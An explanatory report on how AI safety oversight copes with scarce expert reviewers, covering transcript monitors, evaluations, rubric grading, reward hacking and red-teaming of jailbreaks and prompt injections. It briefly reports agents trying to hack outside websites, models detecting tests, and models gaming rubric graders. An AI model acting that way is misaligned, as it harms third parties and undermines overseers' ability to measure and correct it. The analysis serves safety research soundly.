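# Can AI safety oversight scale when qualified human reviewers are scarce?

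## What safety reviewers do and why their number matters

Oversight of an AI system means checking its training, behavior and effects, and having the power to correct or stop the system. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, need people to do this work. Many of the tasks require rare skills. For example, a psychiatrist may have to grade a chatbot's answer to a delusional user, or a security researcher may have to work out whether a model could break into a power company.

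The amount of material to check is growing much faster than the number of people who can check it. Much of it comes from agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing software or running experiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a statement by the developer Anthropic that about 30,000 agents were doing its research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Developers have responded by having models do a growing share of the checking.

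### Where people check a model

Developers first need human reviewers when they shape a model's behavior with examples and grades. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal answers to messages from people in distress, and others rated models' answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses about serious mental health situations and agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of verdicts.

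Before a system is released, red teams attack it on purpose to find its failures before others do. A virologist on a red team might spend a day asking a model for help with a dangerous experiment, splitting the request into steps that look harmless. The virologist then has to judge whether the model's answers would have helped someone without the same training. That judgment is harder to delegate than writing the prompts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even automated red-teaming depends on such judgments, including which behaviors to look for and how to interpret a given run.

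An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. If a model fails a hacking task, an evaluator reads the transcript, a record of the run's instructions, reasoning, actions and results, to find out whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or hit a bug in the test software. Bugs and refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, which is why the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers to pay for such inspection. The evaluator also has to check whether the model recognized the test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test to the model under study.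 A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

People supervise working agents mostly through monitors, which are models that read other models' transcripts and flag suspicious ones. For example, if an agent deleted a log file, a reviewer might read the flagged transcript to decide whether the task called for it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

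Somebody has to investigate when something goes wrong. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. An investigator must find out what instructions and access the agent had, and whether the same thing happened unnoticed in other runs. Users also cause incidents. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small trained team that reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others. Its members can ban accounts, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police.

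### What makes a reviewer qualified

A qualified reviewer has the expertise, access and time to judge a piece of AI work correctly. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out these requirements for model evaluations. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

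Under the code, evaluators first need domain knowledge, shown by a relevant PhD, recognized publications, three years of work in the field, or something equivalent. External evaluators must also have experience in testing models. A virologist without that experience may see a model refuse one request and conclude that the safeguard works, when rewording the request would have got past it. Evaluators need access to the model's reasoning and internal signals where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most risks. External evaluators must also be independent, which the code defines as not depending on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and reaching conclusions free from its control.

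A large general workforce does not supply such people, because one person or a small team must meet all these requirements at once. Few virologists have tested models, few of those have no ties to a developer, and fewer still are free for a month when a release is due. The skills also don't transfer between stages. The psychiatrist who grades answers about delusions, for example, cannot judge a hacking transcript. Developers also cannot simply open their systems to thousands of contractors, because the code's security rules call for limiting the number of people with direct access to a model's parameters.

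Adding more untrained reviewers also doesn't make up for a lack of skill when they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "hard to supervise" when human judgment about it is systematically flawed. If most readers find a misleading safety argument convincing, a majority vote among a hundred of them will approve it.

The code allows a developer to proceed without external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones despite an early effort, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

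### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the problem as an inequality. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the hours that one item takes at the required depth, and C the qualified reviewer hours available in the same period. Real review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

Suppose a team supervises a company's coding agents. It receives 2,000 flagged transcripts a week, and reading one carefully takes half an hour, so reading them all would take 1,000 hours. The team has twenty reviewers who can each read for 30 hours a week, or 600 hours in total. It can either leave 800 transcripts unread or spend 18 minutes on each of the 2,000.

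Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 transcripts are harmful and that a careful reading catches four in five. If the team has time to read them all, it will catch 40 and miss 10. If it reads only 1,200, chosen at random, it will come across about 30 harmful ones and catch 24, missing 26 of the 50. Its weekly report will then list fewer problems than a fully staffed team's would, although the agents behaved no better. Naito points out more generally that institutions respond only to the errors they detect, so an overloaded one gets weaker warnings while it misses more harm.

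Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and built it for patent offices, courts and journals, where outsiders decide how much work arrives. An AI developer chooses how many agents to run, so it could in principle keep V low enough for its reviewers to handle. The inequality is still useful for listing what a developer can change when the load is too high, namely V, L and C.

Lowering V means running fewer agents or sending fewer of their transcripts to people. Running fewer agents puts a company at a disadvantage in a race with other companies. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, which gives companies a strong incentive to involve people less. Sending people only some of the transcripts requires a way to choose them. *The Checking Problem*, a 2026 paper on AI tools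 in regulated firms, has reviewers start with the outputs in which the tool stated the least confidence, but notes that they have nothing to sort by if the tool states none. Under any selection rule, people never see a harmful item that the rule ranks as safe.

Automatic checks, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code, take some of the load without that gamble. The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, shows how far they help. If a share m of the checking is mechanical and people cannot cover the rest, then, in the notation used here,

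share checked = m + (1 − m) × C / (V × L).

If programs can settle 20% of reviews (m = 0.2) and people can cover half of the rest, 60% of the work gets reviewed. If volume doubles and human capacity stays the same, that share falls to 40%. If programs could settle every review (m = 1), volume would not affect the share. Much safety review is far from that point because it requires judgment about what a result means, which no program can settle.

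Reviewers can lower L by reading faster, often with summaries or highlighted passages, but they risk becoming more lenient. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Faster reading also doesn't remove the time a reviewer needs to act on a confirmed problem. And a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless items in a row gets tired and misses the rare bad one.

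Raising C requires hiring, training or longer hours. A company in a hurry may hire unqualified people, which raises the recorded C without adding qualified review. Even good hires only delay the overload if the load keeps compounding. Naito calculates that doubling the reviewer hours postpones the overload by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30 percent a year, and by one year if the load doubles every year. Experienced reviewers may also become scarcer. Gan suggests that people learn to judge work by first doing it, so a company that gives its junior tasks to models will have fewer senior reviewers some years later. Gan says this prediction remains untested.

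### Three ways to divide the work with a model

Delegation here means giving a review task to a model, with people checking all, some or none of its verdicts.

In the most cautious arrangement, a model might write a critique or point to a suspicious step, but a person reads every item and gives the verdict. This lowers L, but human hours still grow with volume because each item takes a person some minutes.

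A model can also make the decisions while people check a sample of them. The human hours needed then depend on the size of the sample and on how many items the model escalates, or passes to a person to decide. Anthropic handles flagged transcripts in a similar way. Automated filtering and AI summaries come first, and people then read about 50 of the remaining transcripts each week. Reading all 100,000 flags would take 10,000 hours a week, even at six minutes each.

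In the last arrangement, a model decides without human review. A company can end up there without choosing to. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor flags one or two in every thousand transcripts. Its decision on the rest is final unless someone also reviews a sample of them.

Large decisions have shifted from people to AI more slowly than review has. Pistillo and colleagues note that people still approve the release of a model, but models increasingly produce, filter and summarize the test results those people rely on. Human approval of a release is therefore weak evidence of how much a person has checked.

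### Two positions on delegation

Some people argue that models can take over most review work as they improve. Growth rates favor this view. Naito proves that capacity keeps up with a compounding load only if it compounds at least as fast. Nobody can train experts at that rate, but a company that buys computing power for more agents can use some of it to run more monitors. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common version of the plan before criticizing it. Developers would build agents that can do safety research and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The agents would then gather the evidence on whether each next generation is safe, and take over the main responsibility once they do every part of the work better than people. Some people go further and expect good training to make vigilant oversight unnecessary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of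 the Loop* (2026) argues that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

Opponents argue that checking AI reviewers recreates the shortage of human ones. Naito argues that if a person is accountable for the result, someone must verify the verifier, and the chain ends with a human whose hours are limited. A second model may add little. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because both models tend to be wrong about the same items. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) accepts AI review as an aid, but not as a substitute for human understanding until there is a strong case that it is safe.

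A model reviewer can save human time even if its verdicts also need checking. The full shortage of reviewers returns only if the hours humans spend auditing the model must grow in proportion to everything it reads, and often they need not. The precision of an audit's error estimate depends on the number of verdicts sampled and hardly at all on the total number the model produced. A few hundred audited verdicts therefore measure the error rate about as precisely for a monitor that reads a hundred million transcripts as for one that reads a million. The model saves less human time if harmful items are so rare that a few hundred transcripts contain none, or if every new model version needs a fresh audit. It saves none if the auditors cannot recognize a wrong verdict, even if they audit a larger sample.

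## Labelling and grading training data

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on human judgments about which answers are good, and they have found several ways to get more training out of each hour of a reviewer's time.

### How human judgments enter training

Some people write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in *The Verge*, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some wrote ideal answers, known as "golden outputs". Others also explained every step toward such an answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, and a single task could take hours.

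Comparing answers is quicker than writing them. In a preference comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores one point higher than B, A has a 73 percent chance of winning. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is called reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward.

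A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit. It is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a grading model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out a common version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight.

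Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 4 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for asking when the pain began, 2 for explaining possible causes, and 2 for not suggesting a painkiller and a nap. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 6 out of 10, the same as an answer that meets every criterion except that one.

For some tasks, a program can check the result by running the model's code or comparing its final number with the known solution. People write the problem and the test but don't grade the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this method as working well where there is a ground truth to check against.

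Automatic checks mainly shape capability. A test suite can confirm that a program runs, but not whether the person who asked for it should have been given it. Safety behavior depends more on demonstrations, comparisons and rubrics, because someone has to judge what makes a good refusal or a good reply to a person in distress. Many rubrics shape both capability and safety. A medical rubric, for example, may reward giving the correct dose of a drug and warning about overdose.

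### The market for expert graders

People without specialist training used to do much of this work, and some still do. A 2025 Nieman Lab article described a freelance journalist who rated chatbot answers for Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI. Most of the projects paid $17 to $20 an hour.

AI companies now also recruit lawyers, doctors, bankers and many other professionals. According to Dzieza, chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable. Programming was an exception, because companies could train models using automatic checks. So they set out to create similar checks for other professions, and have paid billions of dollars for experts to define good work.

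Mercor, a San Francisco company that places such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The Information also reported that Mercor's competitor Handshake was approaching $1 billion a year from AI training, up from an annual rate of $550 million in January.

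Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network, but Dzieza reports Mercor's own figure of about 30,000 people working in a given week. Their hours add up to far fewer than 30,000 full-time jobs. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. That comes to roughly $410 million for the first half of the year. The company's website gave an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Angelo (2026) in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* At that rate, $410 million pays for about 4.8 million hours, which is the work of some 4,800 full-time people, or about six hours a week for each of the 30,000 workers. If the true average pay were half as high, the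 hours would double.

Pay varies widely even within a field. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs compared typical rates for US residents on December 4, 2026. Rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The field named in a job listing is therefore a poor guide to the grader's skill.

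Many of these contractors have expertise, but few have everything a qualified reviewer needs. Access to information is a problem, because the workers Dzieza interviewed did not know which company's model they were training or for what purpose. A reviewer cannot properly judge whether an answer is safe without knowing whether it is for doctors or for anxious teenagers.

Experts are often short of time too. One retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail at, and the time limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She turned off the monitoring software, gave her requests to chatbots and asked how to change them so that the chatbots would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the text sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. The data companies forbid this because they sell human expertise. A developer that buys such data may be training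 its model on another model's judgment without knowing.

The groups that judge specialist answers under closer control have hundreds of members. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations involved more than 170 clinicians. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba employed 141 physicians to build *ClinConsensus*, a test of medical answers. In the largest of their three teams, 100 physicians wrote the cases and 19 more senior ones checked them. The number of senior physicians is a better guide to the supply of qualified reviewers than the millions of people registered with a platform.

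### How one rubric grades many answers

Once an expert has written a rubric, a model can apply it to any number of answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical conversations, is one example. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. An OpenAI model then grades the answers.

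OpenAI's GDPval tests a wider range of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts grade the results by comparing pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. The researchers also trained an automatic grader to imitate these comparisons on a public set of 220 tasks.

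Both tests allow a comparison between the automatic grader and the experts. For HealthBench, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports how well an open model, Gemma-4-31B, matched physicians on 29,511 verdicts. It uses macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the "met" and "not met" categories equal weight, so a grader cannot score well by always giving the more common verdict.

| Test | Measure | Automatic grader and experts | Experts with one another |
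|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Same choice between two pieces of work | 66% | 71% |
| HealthBench | Macro F1 on single criteria | 0.698 | 0.672 |

On these figures, an automatic grader matches an expert's verdict about as well as another expert does. This is only limited reassurance, because the experts often disagree. A grader that matches individual verdicts about this well can still be too generous overall. With Gemma as the grader, *MeditronFO* found that one model scored 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider their grader a full substitute for experts.

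Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can only measure what the rubric covers. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases, and other physicians graded the answers against the same 30 criteria used for the models. The doctors' answers met only 34 percent of the criteria. The 11 leading models in the study averaged between 40 and 52 percent on the full test, though a model graded those answers. Doctors evidently leave out much of what a long checklist rewards, so a model may outscore them by writing more rather than by giving better advice. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the newer HealthBench Professional, which adjusts its scores for answer length.

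### Expert hours for 10,000 answers

Suppose a developer needs grades for 10,000 answers, 100 to each of 100 prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues report that an expert grading a GDPval task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. At that pace, grading every answer individually would take 18,167 hours, or about nine person-years.

Writing the rubrics also takes time. In Zheng and colleagues' project, a physician spent 8 to 16 hours on each case, and another spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. That included writing the case and a reference answer, so the rubric alone would take less. At 15 hours each, 100 rubrics take 1,500 hours. If experts then regrade 2 percent of the answers to check the model, those 200 answers take another 363 hours.

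The saving depends heavily on how long an answer takes to grade. An expert might grade a short chat reply in ten minutes, but GDPval tasks involve documents and spreadsheets.

| Time to grade one answer | Experts grade all 10,000 | 100 rubrics plus a 2% check |
|---|---|---|
| 109 minutes | 18,167 hours | 1,863 hours |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 1,533 hours |

A rubric saves time when it is used to grade more than about eight answers for the long tasks, or more than 90 for the short ones. Reinforcement learning usually produces enough answers for a rubric to save time, because the model keeps answering the same prompts. A developer that grades each prompt's answer only once would do better without a rubric.

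The 2 percent check can estimate how often the grader is wrong only if experts agree on what counts as wrong. If the grader agreed with the checkers as often as GDPval's experts agreed with one another, the grader and checkers would still disagree on 58 of the 200 answers. A second expert would need about 105 more hours to review those 58. Rare errors are harder to catch. If the grader had approved 10 dangerous answers among the 10,000, a random sample of 200 would have only an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them.

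### Feedback from written principles

Developers can save more expert time by having a model produce the judgments from a written set of principles. Anthropic introduced this method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers in light of a principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, as it would have on human ones. People still supplied the comparisons that taught the model to be helpful.

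The 2022 principles were general and applied to every prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a more recent move toward separate criteria for each prompt, and models now often write these criteria too. Their own experiments used rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. In such a system, one model writes the rubric, another applies it, and a third learns from the result.

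People still have to decide what the principles say and which takes priority when two conflict. The physicians who built *ClinConsensus* worked from a list of 73 general criteria. One is to cover emergencies that are reasonably probable, and another is to avoid making a user's health anxiety worse. If a worried user reports mild chest pain, an answer may not be able to meet both. It matters that someone with clinical experience makes that choice first, because a model can then repeat it a million times.

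### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader approves, even when the grader is wrong. A model is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, both using rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the grades against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on about 83 percent of medical criteria. But during the medical run, it began to count more criteria as met, and the share of these that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39 percent early on to 65 percent by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

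The graders tended to make a few kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or giving credit for a claim that the answer never stated. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A second grader may therefore repeat the errors of the first.

A better grader did not fix gaps in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics to judge the medical run with the strong grader, it preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and much more long-winded. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 percent went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Listing the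 facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

In medicine, missing the one decision that matters can be dangerous, but a model graded on rubrics can make up the lost points with advice nobody asked for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this in a real training run. In one example, the instruction to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. After training, the model covered more of its rubrics, but its answers were less appropriate by physicians' criteria that it had not trained on.

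Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the criteria into a few broad dimensions, so that minor points cannot as easily offset a serious omission. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes a fixed template for pleasing the grader less useful. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal inside the model being trained, which peaked at about the same time as the panel's score. But that score came from the same rubrics, so the signal cannot reliably reveal that the rubrics are incomplete.

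A person can look for that problem by comparing answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric. This need not take many hours when the damage is widespread. Fifty comparisons at 109 minutes each take 91 hours, and if experts shared the panel's preferences, they would choose the untrained model's answer in about 39 of them, far more than chance would explain. We don't know whether doctors and scientists share the panel's overall preferences, because Mahmoud and colleagues checked its members against human graders only on single criteria.

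## Red-teaming models before release

Graders mostly see how a model handles ordinary prompts. Red teams spend much of their time looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being rewritten for each one. Red teams also try prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for a user.

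### From choosing the harms to retesting

A red team must first decide which harms to look for. To prepare for models that might help experts create new pathogens, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). At eight hours a day, that is 400 hours of expert time before testing starts. The team must also define what counts as a violation. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends agreeing on a definition beforehand, because the same code can protect a network or break into it. It scores the request separately from the response, so a model that refuses a legitimate request also fails.

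The developer then recruits people to attack the model. Besides using its own staff, OpenAI hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* how Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts. A red team may also find problems that nobody had listed. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of a speaking model that sometimes imitated the user's voice.

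Red-teamers get more done per hour when they can see why an attack failed. OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) versions of its models with some safeguards removed. OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning of its monitors and switch off individual protections to test the others.

A successful attack still needs confirmation, because it may not work twice. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran a selection of successful attacks from a public contest on the same models, and many of them failed. Other claims do not hold up when checked. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. A jailbreak can also make a model less capable,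 so OpenAI has the jailbroken model attempt hacking tasks to see how much of its skill is left.

Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of confirmed cybersecurity jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The total score across these factors sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Reviewers have to know what attackers can already do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. That would have been serious in December 2021, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

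Finally, the developer fixes the weakness and repeats the attack and variations of it. Programs can do much of this retesting. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found that none had become materially more effective.

Experts may spend only a small part of their time attacking the model. Suppose a biological exercise finds ten universal jailbreaks, each taking seven hours, and each jailbreak produces 20 long answers that a specialist needs an hour apiece to assess. The attacks take 70 hours and the assessments 200. Adding a 400-hour workshop like OpenAI's brings the total to 670 hours, about a tenth of which is spent attacking.

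### Published effort and results

Dziemian and colleagues studied a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. There were about 31 attempts for every success, and each success cost the organizers less than $5 in prize money. However, a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Four of the five attack templates that worked most widely came from one person each.

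Finding flaws takes far more work when a model is well defended. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a specific task.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the best figures on experts' time. It compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a published jailbreak that made the first system answer questions about biological misuse. Getting the second system to do so took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

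| Exercise | Total effort | Findings | Effort per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 prompt injections | 31 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty (SC Media) | 1,000 hours | 2 task-specific jailbreaks | 500 hours |
| Earlier system (UK AISI) | 10 minutes | 1 universal jailbreak | 10 minutes |
| Later system (UK AISI) | Over 7 hours | 1 universal jailbreak | Over 7 hours |

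The bounty and the UK AISI tests are not directly comparable. UK AISI used experts, while a public bounty also attracts beginners, whose hours may add little. The targets also differed.

### Why better safeguards raise the hours per finding

If an attempt takes h hours and succeeds with probability p, then on average

hours per finding = h / p.

In the contest, 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At three minutes an attempt, a success would take about 35 minutes against Gemini and ten hours against Opus.

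Developers make attacks less likely to succeed by adding layers of protection. The model may refuse, one filter may check the conversation, and another may monitor the model's internal activity. If an attack had a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers failed independently, it would have a one in a thousand chance of getting past all three. Layers that miss the same attacks add much less protection. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely.

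Protection against jailbreaks still varies widely by type of harm and by model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time needed to break a system at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers could bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested. The number of jailbreaks a red team finds is therefore a poor measure of a system's safety without the hours spent finding them.

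Better safeguards make red-teaming more expensive just as models become more dangerous to release untested. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, offered $300,000 in prizes when it relaunched its platform in October, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

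### Automated attackers against people

OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the model with human attackers on a copy of scenarios from a contest, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios, and people succeeded in 13 percent.

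The gap is large, but the human figure looks low. In the original contest, people broke even the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, which could account for much of the difference.

An earlier comparison also found that automated attacks did better, but by a smaller margin. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated attacks succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent. Only 5.2 percent of the participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled to begin with. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning.

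*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons. An open contest includes many beginners, so its average understates what a good attacker can do. An automated system may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so it can be the better choice even if a smaller share of them succeeds.

Figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that people still find weaknesses that automated attackers miss. OpenAI trains its models against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's GPT-Red tests fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent, about an 18-fold drop. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its public contests on the same two models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27 percent to 8.5 percent, about a threefold drop. The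 tests differ in their scenarios and in how they measure success, but the training seems to have protected the model better against GPT-Red than against outside attackers.

Computing costs are harder to compare with wages. One part of the automated red-teaming for GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, that is $300,000, or about 3,500 hours of an expert's time at $86 an hour, the average rate Mercor reported. The estimate covers computing for the model under attack but not for the attacker. OpenAI also used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest training runs after the initial text-prediction stage, though a company can spread that cost over many models.

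### What specialists still do

People have been better than automated attackers at inventing new kinds of attack, though their lead is shrinking. In 2024, OpenAI said automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) lists several strategies that worked on many models and that people had discovered but automated methods had not. It also notes that people often miss effective attacks that look unnatural to them. An early version of GPT-Red has since found a new class of attack that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. A developer that relies only on people or only on automated attackers will probably miss some attacks.

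Judging whether an answer is truly dangerous is harder to delegate. UK AISI cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it. An automatic grader can check whether an answer contains the expected steps, but a specialist may see that one of them would fail in practice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran into this problem when it tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals. On one task, an answer was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both grading criteria, but SecureBio's experts still had concerns about its efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work.

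Experiments often can't settle such a question in biology, because a full test would mean making the dangerous thing. Hacking is easier to test, since a team can run an exploit against a copy of the target on an isolated computer. Automatic graders can therefore take over more of the checking for hacking than for biology.

Few people can red-team models for biological risks, and developers restrict who may try. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, reviewed new applicants, and required everyone to keep their findings confidential. UK AISI formed a team that combined experts in attacking models with experts in biosecurity. Even fewer people can test for nuclear weapons risks, because much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer is classified. The reviewer needs a security clearance, and the developer's own staff may not be allowed to hear the full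 reasons for a verdict.

Developers also go back to the same testers. The four firms that tested GPT-6 Astra had worked with OpenAI on earlier releases and knew its policies and safeguards, which saves time. But a team that attacks every release may come to rely on the same ideas, and its failure to find anything is then weaker evidence that a newcomer would also find nothing.

### When to stop

A red team can always try something else, so someone has to decide when it has searched enough. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model in the contest grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so a team that planned to stop when it found nothing new would have had no reason to stop.

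A developer can instead decide in advance how many hours must pass without a serious finding. If a team finds nothing in T hours, and every hour had the same chance of success, then it can be 95 percent confident that

average hours per finding > T / 3.

To show that a universal jailbreak takes more than 100 hours to find on average, a developer therefore needs 300 hours of red-teaming without one. The count should restart after each fix, because the fix may have introduced a new vulnerability. The Fable 5 bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which supports an average of more than 333 hours per jailbreak. That is impressive for a defense, but attackers who spent 10,000 hours after release could still find as many as 30. Attackers more skilled than the bounty's participants might need far less time.

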